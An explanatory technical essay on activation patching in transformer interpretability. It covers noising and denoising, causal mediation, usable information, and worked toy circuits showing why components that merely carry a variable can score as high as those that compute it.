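# Carrying versus computing: how to read high effects in activation patching

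## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is an experimental method for locating the parts of a neural network that matter for a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores an intermediate vector, inserts it into a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Papers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, sometimes meaning one variant and sometimes the whole family. Faster approximations exist for large models, but the exact method remains the standard. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), for example, examines one such approximation and treats activation patching as the causal reference for locating a behaviour inside a model.

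Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. Interpreting a patching result requires knowing how a transformer stores and moves information.

### Residual states, heads and MLPs

A decoder transformer predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a browser tool for non-experts. For each token the model keeps a vector, and every layer adds to it. The vector at one token position after one layer is a residual state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

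$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the joint output of the layer's attention heads at that position, and $m$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The series starts from $h_i^{(0)}$, which encodes the token and its place in the sentence, so every later residual state is that vector plus whatever the model's components (its heads and MLPs) have added at the position so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Components read from it and add to it, and what one adds stays there unless a later one removes it.

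Heads and MLPs differ in what they can reach. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of one head at position $i$ in a form that, with layer indices and normalisation left out, reads

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ set how much the head draws from each position $j$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ sets what it takes from a state and writes at the destination. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. An MLP transforms only the state at its own position. Only attention moves information between token positions, so any information about the Colosseum that affects the prediction at the end of "The Colosseum is in" must have passed through at least one attention head.

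To produce its answer, the model multiplies the last layer's state at the last position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum with one term per component, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding.

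### One experiment on two prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts. The model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The experiment described below studies the model's behaviour on the Colosseum prompt.

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and store its activations. This is the clean run.
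2. Run it on "The Louvre is in" and store those activations as well, along with the output. This is the corrupted run. The word is a convention, since the prompt is perfectly well formed.
3. Choose one activation, for example the output of a single head or the residual state at the last token of the landmark's name after layer 10. Run the Louvre prompt again and, at that site only, overwrite the vector with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream from the altered vector.
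4. Read the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" and compare them with those of the two stored runs.

Repeating the last two steps over layers, positions and components gives a map of scores. To patch position by position, the two prompts must line up token by token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore swap key tokens only for similar ones of equal sequence length. If a model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the landmark that replaces it must also be four tokens long.

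The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The patching effect is the share of the gap between the two stored runs that the patch closes:

$$E = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch raises the corrupted run's logit difference to +2. The effect is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Most scores fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside this range. For example, a component that works against the right answer can score below 0.

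The logit difference has two advantages as a metric. It cancels anything that raises both candidates equally, such as a component that promotes city names in general. It is also close to linear in the residual state, so a component's contribution depends little on what the other components have done. Probabilities are less linear. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

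A middling score can come from a patch that merely damages the model. If the patched model favours neither city, the logit difference is 0, which with the numbers above gives a score of 0.5, although the patch has transmitted nothing about Rome. Looking at the two logits separately exposes the problem. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) use a different safeguard when measuring how often a patch flips an answer. They count a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 0.30 of the probability.

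### Restoring a corrupted run and damaging a clean one

The experiment above, called denoising, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. It tests sufficiency, or whether this one activation is enough to restore the behaviour when the rest of the run starts from the corrupted prompt. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. It tests necessity, or whether the behaviour persists without the clean value at that site. The noising score is the drop in $LD$ caused by the patch, as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, $(LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}) / (LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}})$.

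Denoising and noising can give completely different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B still has its corrupted value, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C can work from either, denoising A restores the behaviour, and noising A does no visible harm because B still supplies the clean value. Real models contain both arrangements, since a later head may depend on an earlier one and some heads duplicate the work of others. An experimenter who only noises clean runs may therefore miss a component that contributes a lot in normal operation.

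Their toy circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds the whole circuit (both word embeddings, the head and the neuron). Denoising finds only the neuron, since neither the head's output nor the word "Peace" is enough alone. Patching the neuron restores the answer even though the head still has its corrupted output, because the neuron's stored value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". A denoising score therefore includes the effect of all the earlier computation that produced the patched vector.

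### Only the difference between the prompts

Activation patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts are in English, state a location, and call for the name of a city. Components that establish these things produce much the same output in either run, so exchanging their outputs changes little, even if the model would do badly without them. Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Here patching identifies components that deal with which leader it is, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country.

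What the experiment measures therefore depends on the corrupted prompt. Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the prompt. A pair of prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" would show where it determines which attribute of the Colosseum to recall. With the landmark pair, any patch at the opening word "The" scores exactly 0, because the causal mask blocks information from the name that follows and the states at that position are the same in both runs at every layer. A low score may mean that a component plays no part in the task, or only that it does the same thing on both prompts.

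Some studies corrupt the original prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens instead of writing a second prompt. Meng and colleagues did this in their work on factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that do not occur with ordinary text, and they recommend swapping tokens, but they do not call the noise results illusory.

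### Total, direct and path-specific effects

The vocabulary for patching results comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's influence passes through a given intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease.

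The total effect of the drug is the difference in outcome between treatment and no treatment when patients' aspirin use can change in response. The direct effect is the difference that treatment makes when each patient's aspirin intake stays at its untreated level. The indirect effect is the difference in outcome when untreated patients are given the aspirin they would have taken under treatment. A path-specific effect generalises this to any chosen set of routes. The change travels along those routes, while every other link passes on the value it would have had without the change.

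In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In a nonlinear one they need not.

A language model can be run on the same sentence with and without an edit, whereas no patient can be observed both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which applied Pearl's definitions to neurons and attention heads. In one example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep the "nurse" sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes in the "man" sentence, which is activation patching under another name. On a separate set of sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to, intervening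 on 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

In Pearl's scheme, as in the nurse example, the cause is the change to the input and the component is the mediator. Later work on circuits often treats the component itself as the cause. From here on, a head's direct effect means the part of its effect on the output that passes through no other component and reaches the logits only through the sum of residual writes.

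Research on factual recall uses the same terms differently. Meng and colleagues call the plain patching effect of a residual state its "indirect effect". They measure it as the probability of the right answer with the clean state restored, minus its probability in the corrupted run. They call it "indirect" because the effect runs from the subject's name through that state to the answer. The state may act on the output by itself or through later components, and the measurement includes both. Their "direct effect", which they mention in a footnote and set aside as noisy, flows through components other than the chosen state, which makes it nearly the reverse of a head's direct effect as defined above.

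None of these definitions covers what happens at the patched site, and a recent experiment shows why that matters. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave the model Gemma-3-4B a rule of the form "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by examples and a number. Copying the residual state at the last token from a run in which the condition had the opposite truth value flipped the answer almost every time at layers 21 and 22. Patching at the number worked best at layers 14 and 15, with flip rates of 0.83 and 0.75, and had no effect by layer 20. They conclude that the model first computes the truth value at the number and only later moves it to the last token. If so, patching scores higher where the truth value arrives than where it is computed. But the evidence for computation at the number is also a patching score, so it needs the same scrutiny. *Weight Patching* (2026)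 cautiously describes the sites that activation patching finds as places where information becomes causally effective, and includes routing modules and bottlenecks among them. A high score could therefore mark a place where the model works something out or one that the result only passes through.

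## The difference between carrying a variable and computing it

Telling these two cases apart requires a definition of computing. No component of a transformer meets the most obvious one, which is that a component computes a variable if its output contains information about the variable that its input lacked. The weights are fixed during a run and the forward pass is deterministic, so the tokens determine every later state. Anyone with the weights and enough time could work out from the word "Colosseum" whatever the last layer will hold about Rome.

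The general rule is the data processing inequality. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

so processing $X$ cannot raise its mutual information with $Y$, the amount that knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$.

### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that this inequality is a poor guide in machine learning. Their example is a message encrypted with a known public key. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so by Shannon's measure the two texts are equally informative about anything a reader might want to predict. Any real reader predicts much better from the plain text, because decryption makes the information usable without adding to it.

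They measure usable information relative to a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The last term is the lowest average loss (negative log-likelihood) that any predictor in the class achieves when it receives $X$, and the term before it is the lowest loss without $X$. If the class contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with Gaussian error of a fixed size, the result is the variance of $Y$ times $R^2$, the share of that variance that a linear regression on $X$ explains. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase as a network processes its input. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, points out that derived features create no new information and only make existing information easier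 to use.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a residual state holds two independent random bits, $a$ and $b$, each in its own direction, and that the variable of interest, $c$, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The state determines $c$ completely, yet a linear regression on $a$ and $b$ explains none of its variance. An MLP with two neurons can write $c$ into the state:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

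where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The mutual information between the state and $c$ is one bit both before and after the MLP acts, while $R^2$ for a linear readout rises from 0 to 1.

### The two definitions

A computing component is an attention head or MLP whose output holds a variable in usable form when its inputs did not. Testing for this requires giving the readout all the inputs at once, which for a head include the states at every position it can attend to. A carrier is a state or component that affects the model's output through a variable that was already usable in its input.

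Whether a component carries or computes a variable depends on which variable is named, which prompts are used and which readouts are allowed. The two-neuron MLP computes $c$ if readouts are linear and both bits vary. If $b$ is 0 on every prompt, $c$ equals $a$, so a linear readout can already find $c$ in the input and the MLP only carries it. The MLP also counts as a carrier if small neural networks are allowed as readouts, since such a network could compute $c$ from the two bits itself.

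Linear readouts are a reasonable default because transformer heads and MLPs read from the residual stream through linear projections. The forum post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* describes how heads read through their query and key matrices and MLPs through their first matrix. A narrower class of readouts would include only the projections found in the model's later components.

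*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure that fits the definition of computing closely. It gives the information in $Z$ about $Y$ that is usable beyond what a third variable $W$ provides. Let $Z$ be a component's output and $W$ everything the component reads:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid W) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W, Z)$$

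The value is positive for a component that computes $Y$ and close to zero for one that carries it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible readout, the value is exactly zero for every component, because $Z$ is a function of $W$.

A variable can be usable without the model relying on it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe (a predictor trained on internal states) finds information that has no influence on the output. Patching can show that a variable at a site influences the output, and comparing readouts before and after a component can show whether the component made the variable usable. Claiming that the model computes a variable at some component and then uses it requires both kinds of evidence.

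A residual state is a running sum with no parameters, so it can carry a variable but not compute one. Saying that a model computes a truth value "at layer 14" can only be shorthand for a claim about the heads and MLPs that wrote to the state up to that layer. Even a very high patching effect at a residual state shows only that the state carries something. *Weight Patching* uses "carrier" in almost the opposite sense, for components whose own parameters help produce a target state, which are candidate computing components in the terms above.

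### Cases that test the definitions

A head may copy a vector but write it in different directions from the ones it read. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a small model that rotates two binary inputs by 20 degrees and then determines whether both are 1. The inputs (1, 0) become roughly (0.94, −0.34). Neither number equals an input, but another matrix can undo the rotation, so a linear readout recovers both bits exactly. The rotation therefore carries the bits, and only the last step computes. The rotation would count as computing if the readout were limited to single coordinates, or if a later component read only a few directions, since the vector might then be usable only in its new form.

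Copying a variable to another token position does not count as computing it either. When an attention head copies a name, the name may be new at the destination, but it was already in one of the head's inputs.

An amplifier is harder to recognise. An MLP that reads a signal and writes more of the same signal can have a large patching effect, because the logits grow with the signal. But a linear readout could predict the variable just as well before the MLP, so the MLP is a carrier. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements that look identical when one patches whole components. In mediation, component A affects the output through component B, while in amplification A affects the output directly and B also reads from A and boosts or cancels its signal. Patching single paths distinguishes the two, because only amplification has a direct route from A to the output. It does not show whether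 a mediating B passes on A's signal or computes something new from it. Calling an amplifier a carrier also assumes that the readout's weights can be any size. Xu and colleagues derive estimation bounds for linear families, including one that limits the size of the weights. Under such a limit, a readout cannot fully use a faint signal, so amplifying the signal does make it more usable.

Sometimes no single output holds the variable. Suppose the MLP in the two-bit example has only its second neuron, which writes −2 along some direction, and $a$ and $b$ each add 1 along the same direction. The sum along that direction is $c$, although the neuron's output alone is not. The MLP still counts as computing $c$ under the conditional measure, because a linear readout with access to only $a$ and $b$ lacks exactly what the neuron adds. By contrast, if ten layers each add a share of evidence for "Rome",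 a linear readout given all ten outputs can add them itself. The state carries the total, and any computing happened in the components that produced the shares.

A head that copies one of several items carries the item's content, but it also selects which item to copy. For example, in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first finding the position of the right option and then fetching the letter at that position. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D, and a second prompt uses different labels, with the right option in second place and labelled Q. If a site holds the position, swapping in its value from the second prompt should make the model answer B, the label of the second option in the original prompt. If the site holds the letter, the model should answer Q.

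The head that fetches the letter has all the letters in its inputs, and also the position if an earlier component has worked it out. A linear readout of those inputs may still fail to recover the letter at that position. If the letters are replaced with four independent numbers of equal variance and the position varies uniformly at random, the best linear readout of the inputs weights the four numbers equally and explains a quarter of the variance of the selected one. The head's attention weights select a single number, so a linear readout of its output explains all of the variance. In that sense the head computes the selected item, although it copies the content unchanged and may take the position from elsewhere. If the right option is fourth in every prompt, a linear readout of the inputs can recover its letter, and the same head is only a carrier. The name-copying heads in indirect object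 identification raise the same problem.

One component can also compute one variable while carrying another. If the two-bit MLP had a third neuron that passed on $a$, the MLP's output would contain both $c$, which it computes, and $a$, which it carries. Patching the whole output replaces both, and if later components read only $a$, the entire effect comes from $a$.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a more complicated system works. Researchers apply it to networks by matching each variable in the algorithm to a site in the network and then swapping activations. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. They hypothesise that the network computes $x+y$ at a site $L_1$, holds $z$ at a site $L_2$, and then adds the two values.

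1. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives 6.
2. Set its intermediate sum to the value it would have on (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3, or 12.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the representation at $L_1$ with the one from its run on (4, 5, 6).
4. Check whether the network also gives 12.

If the algorithm and the network agree for every pair of inputs, and also agree in the matching test at $L_2$, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The swap is ordinary activation patching, but the hypothesis predicts an exact output for each pair, so a rise in the logit difference is not enough to pass the test.

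The agreement in step 4, which Geiger and colleagues present as a test of whether the network computes $x+y$ at $L_1$, can also hold at sites that don't compute the sum. Suppose a head copies the sum from $L_1$ to a later site, $L_3$, and the final addition reads only $L_3$. Replacing $L_3$ with its value from (4, 5, 6) also gives 12, and the agreement holds for every other pair of inputs too. It also holds before $x+y$ is computed, since replacing the embeddings of $x$ and $y$ together gives 4 + 5 + 3. The swapped-in value comes complete from another run, so the result depends only on what the rest of the network does with it, not on how it was produced.

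Addition is also an awkward example of computing. If $x$ and $y$ are linearly readable, a linear readout can recover their sum without any component computing it first. The last digit of the sum is different. It drops back to 0 when the sum reaches 10, so no linear readout of the two numbers can recover it.

A match at $L_3$ leaves open which component computed the matched variable, even though the formal theory includes a guarantee about mechanisms. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), abstraction guarantees that each high-level mechanism faithfully renders the mechanisms of the matching low-level variables. In the 2023 formulation by Geiger and colleagues, an alignment assigns some low-level variables to high-level ones and "forgets" the rest. If $L_3$ stands for $x+y$ and the alignment forgets $L_1$, the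 mechanism behind $L_3$ includes everything between the embeddings and $L_3$. That whole stretch of the network turns $x$ and $y$ into their sum, so the match is compatible with the guarantee whichever component in the stretch does the addition.

Researchers can test whether $L_3$ computes the sum or only carries it by using a more detailed hypothesis, with one variable for the sum at $L_1$ and another for the copy at $L_3$. This hypothesis predicts that a swap at $L_1$ will also change the value at $L_3$. A rival hypothesis, in which $L_3$ computes the sum directly from $x$ and $y$, predicts that the value at $L_3$ will stay the same. Causal abstraction can therefore distinguish carrying from computing, but only if the researcher includes both sites in the algorithm.

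Results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that this difference matters in practice. They tested Gemma-2 2B on grade-school science questions, with the answer letter as the hypothesised variable. Their method learns which directions of a residual state best match that variable. Swaps produced the predicted answer 94% of the time in the best layer and 88% of the time on average over all layers, taking the best token position in each. A model doesn't need to compute the same letter again in every layer, so most of these successful matches are probably at states that merely carry it.

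### The objection that the distinction depends on the description

If the verdict changes with the readouts and the choice of sites, one may doubt that it concerns the network at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. The tokens determine every state, so the information about every variable is there from the beginning.
2. Whether a variable is usable at a site therefore depends on the class of readouts.
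3. Nothing in the network favours one class of readouts over another.
4. The division into components is also a choice. An MLP that works out a value and a head that copies it can count as one unit, and that unit computes.
5. So whether something carries or computes is a fact about the description and not about the network.

The claims about information and usability are correct, which is why the definitions include a class of readouts. But the claim that nothing in the network singles out a class of readouts is too strong. Later heads and MLPs have particular weights, and what those weights can extract from a state does not depend on the observer. Components can also be merged, but this replaces a question about the head with one about a larger unit, and the answer for the head stays the same. The conclusion does not follow, because for a given set of components the two descriptions predict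 different results in some experiments.

One way to tell carrying from computing is to change a single input. For the toy "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, which has a copying head and a combining neuron, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two extra sets of corrupted prompts, one replacing "Nobel" with a random word and the other replacing "Peace". If the head only carries "Nobel", its output changes only in the first set. If it already combined the words, its output would change in both sets, as the neuron's does. The test is less useful for a variable that depends on only one word. For example, a component that retrieves the city for a landmark and a component that copies the landmark's name both respond to the landmark alone.

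In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) offer a more direct test. They study networks in which separate modules exchange messages. A source module has the facts about who holds each object, and a receiver module has the facts about where each person is and gives the answer. For the question "Where is the football?", the source's message might name the holder, and the receiver then looks up that person's location in its own memory, which He and Wu call recombination. In a relay, the message already contains the final answer and the receiver forwards it. Cutting the channel breaks both kinds of network, so it can't distinguish them. The standard patch usually can't either, because the forwarded answer and the recombined answer are the same word.

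They address this by choosing a second input for which each kind of receiver would give a different answer. In the first input, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football in the kitchen. They insert the source's message from the second input into a run on the first. A receiver that doesn't use the message outputs "room", one that carries a finished answer outputs "kitchen", and one that computes the answer from Bill's name and its own memory outputs "hospital".

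The test was correct in all 4,096 cases on small networks built either to relay or to recombine. He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. Accuracy, ablation and a standard patch gave the same results for both, but the new test showed that one relayed and the other recombined. In their main experiment, on language models with 6.9 million parameters, the inserted message produced the recombined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the intervention. Restoring only the receiver's original memory queries reversed the change in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the message had worked by redirecting the receiver's lookup.

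These results are strong evidence that the distinction has experimental consequences, though the setting is favourable because the main models have a single channel between modules and the facts divide neatly between the two memories. He and Wu acknowledge that an intervention in a large pretrained model leaves other pathways open. They also tested an interface in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer, but this still requires knowing in advance where the relevant message passes.

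### What remains a matter of degree

There is no natural threshold at which a variable becomes usable. One component may raise the $R^2$ of a truth value from 0 to 0.6, and a later one may raise it from 0.6 to 0.9. The later component carries what was already readable and also does part of the computing. Calling it only one or the other requires an arbitrary cut-off, so the $R^2$ values before and after the component are more informative than the label.

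The match between an algorithm and a network is also usually partial. In two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues tested a variable that records whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so swapping in the variable from the second sum should change the first answer from 42 to 32. With the learned-directions method they used for the answer letters, swaps produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% of the time in the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. Swaps may fail because the model represents the carry only on some inputs, because the chosen directions capture only part of it, or because the model adds numbers in another way.

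## Why a carrier can score as high as the component that computes

A three-component network is enough to show why patching scores do not reveal where a model computes a variable. Its prompt has three tokens. The first encodes a bit $a$, the second encodes a bit $b$, and the network answers at the third.

1. Head M copies $a$ from position 1 to position 2.
2. An MLP at position 2 computes $V = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.
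3. Head R copies $V$ from position 2 to position 3.

The logit difference is $2V - 1$, so it is +1 when $V$ is 1 and −1 when $V$ is 0. No linear readout can recover $V$ from the MLP's input across the four possible prompts, so the MLP is a computing component. M and R are mover heads and only carry information.

The clean input is (1, 0), with a logit difference of +1, and the corrupted input is (0, 0), with a logit difference of −1. Restoring M's output in the corrupted run puts $a = 1$ next to $b = 0$ at position 2. The MLP then outputs 1, R copies it, and the logit difference rises to +1. The patching effect is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 1. The same calculation for the other sites gives this table.

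| Site restored in the corrupted run | What the site does | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of $a$ | carries $a$ | +1 | 1 |
| Output of M | carries $a$ | +1 | 1 |
| Position-2 state before the MLP | carries $a$ and $b$ | +1 | 1 |
| Output of the MLP | computes $V$ | +1 | 1 |
| Position-2 state after the MLP | carries $a$, $b$ and $V$ | +1 | 1 |
| Output of R | carries $V$ | +1 | 1 |
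| Final state at position 3 | carries $V$ | +1 | 1 |
| Position-1 state after M has read it | holds $a$, but nothing reads it | −1 | 0 |
| Embedding of $b$ | has the same value in both runs | −1 | 0 |

Seven sites score 1, but only one is the output of a component that computes. Noising produces the same scores, because a corrupted value at any of the seven sites lowers the clean run's logit difference to −1. The position-1 state scores 0 after M has read it, although it still holds $a$ in usable form.

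If we replace the MLP with one that only copies $a$, no component computes XOR any more, but every score on these two prompts stays the same because $b$ is 0 and $a$ therefore equals $V$. A pair that changes $b$, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1), would reveal the substitution. It would also lower M's score to 0, since M's output is the same on both prompts. But R and the original MLP both score 1 on every pair that changes $V$. Well-chosen pairs, including same-value pairs, can show that a site carries $V$ and not $a$. They can't distinguish the MLP from R, because both outputs hold $V$.

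### Unbranched chains

The tie follows from the shape of the network. Write the part of the computation that differs between the runs as a chain of values

$$s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}, c_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

where $s_0$ is the changed part of the input, $s_n$ determines the logit difference, and $c_k$ is anything else that step $k$ reads. Each $c_k$ is the same in both runs, as $b$ is in the example. Suppose a patch sets $s_k$ to its clean value. Step $k+1$ then receives exactly what it received in the clean run, so $s_{k+1}$ is also clean, and so is every later value up to $s_n$. The effect is 1 for every $k$.

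This argument does not depend on $f_k$, the function that normally produces the patched value, so $f_k$ could be XOR, a lookup of a stored fact or a plain copy.

Changing the replacement value does not distinguish the MLP from R either. If R copies exactly and nothing else reads the MLP's output, a given value has the same effect on the answer whether it replaces the MLP's output or R's. Zeros, averages and values from a third prompt therefore all give the two components equal scores. Severing, which freezes later outputs during a patch, adds information about the route, such as whether M affects the answer only through the MLP.

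Transformers have many parallel routes, so most single components score below 1. But the final state at the last position scores 1 in any model and on any task, because the logits depend on nothing else. So do the states at all positions after any one layer, if patched together, since the later layers have no other input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates this to the fact that an outcome can depend on an intermediate event, and that event on an earlier one, without the outcome depending on the earlier one. For example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and the hiker survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. Such cases cannot arise if the intermediate variable lies on every path from cause to outcome and takes each of its values in response to some value of the cause. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks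 among neurons or attention heads, but notes that the whole residual vector can be viewed as one. High scores for whole residual states are therefore partly due to the architecture.

### When the carrier scores higher

When several components compute in parallel, a carrier can also score far higher than any of them. Suppose ten MLPs at one position each compute a different clue $V_i$ that is not usable before that MLP acts. Every clue is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. No MLP's output affects another's, and each MLP writes $V_i/10$ along the same direction. A single head copies the sum $S$ of these outputs to the last position, where the logit difference is $2S - 1$.

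Restoring one MLP in the corrupted run raises $S$ from 0 to 0.1 and the logit difference from −1 to −0.8, so its effect is 0.2 / 2, or 0.1. Restoring the head's output raises $S$ to 1, so its effect is 1. The head is the only component that computes nothing, yet it scores ten times as high as any of the others, and a search that keeps only components above 0.2 would return the head alone. *Weight Patching* calls this kind of component an aggregation bottleneck.

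Suppose we add an MLP at the last position that gives the clean answer when $S$ exceeds 0.5 and the corrupted answer otherwise. Restoring one clue raises $S$ only to 0.1, and corrupting one lowers it only to 0.9, so neither crosses the threshold. Each of the ten original MLPs therefore scores 0 in both directions, while the head still scores 1 in both.

Something similar happened when researchers studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. They looked at features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network (a sparse autoencoder) finds and that people can often interpret. They found a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but they found nothing feeding into it because their method kept only features that affected the final output. Mueller applied the same method but measured effects on the layer-3 feature itself.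 This revealed earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then others for sequences of numbers, and then others for increasing sequences. This is a single case, and the features were labeled by hand, but it shows how a search based on effects on the output can find where a result takes effect and miss the steps that produce it.

### What noising and denoising each miss

Noising and denoising agree on the XOR chain. They give different results when a component needs two inputs that both differ between the runs, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. There, noising finds both the head that copies "Nobel" and the neuron that combines the two words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Denoising therefore finds only the component that computes in this circuit, but it may not do so in others.

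We can test this idea by adding one more head that copies the neuron's result to a later position, where the model gives its answer. If we count the circuit only as working or failing, the scores are as follows.

| Site | What the site does | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | carries the first word | 1 | 0 |
| Embedding of "Peace" | carries the second word | 1 | 0 |
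| First head | carries the first word | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron | computes the combination | 1 | 1 |
| Added head | carries the combination | 1 | 1 |

Denoising misses the first head because that head acts before the two words are combined, but it finds the neuron and the added head, which act afterwards. Heimersheim and Nanda say that the components found by denoising form a cross-section of the circuit, which can be pictured as a cut across every route to the answer. The neuron and the added head are each one such cut. The first head's output and the embedding of "Peace" together form a third, since restoring both brings back "Prize", although neither computes anything.

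The neuron behaves like an AND gate, which needs both inputs. An OR gate needs only one, so noising a single input has no effect but denoising one does, the reverse of the AND case. In a circuit that contains both kinds of gate, both tests can miss the same component. If two heads each copy "Nobel" and the neuron can use either copy, noising one head has no effect because the other still supplies the word. Denoising one head has no effect either, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

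In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both noising and denoising to sort the connections between components. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate, which adds its inputs. In GPT-2 small, the AND gates they found usually joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function.

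The sorting describes how inputs combine, which helps in finding backups, but it does not separate carrying from computing. An ADDER gate may have a single input, so a component that only relays its input counts as an ADDER. On the prompt pair used above, every connection that either test finds in the XOR network is classed as ADDER, including the one from M to the MLP that computes $V$.

An AND result is more informative because it implies that something combines the inputs nonlinearly, but it doesn't necessarily show which component does this. Suppose a component B only adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a later MLP responds when the total exceeds 1.5. Corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, and when both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so B looks like an AND gate. If the MLP's threshold were 0.5 instead, B would look like an OR gate, even though it still only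 adds. Chen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the receiving component connects directly to the output, and acknowledge that further gates in between make the effects hard to isolate. Most components of a deep transformer have many layers after them.

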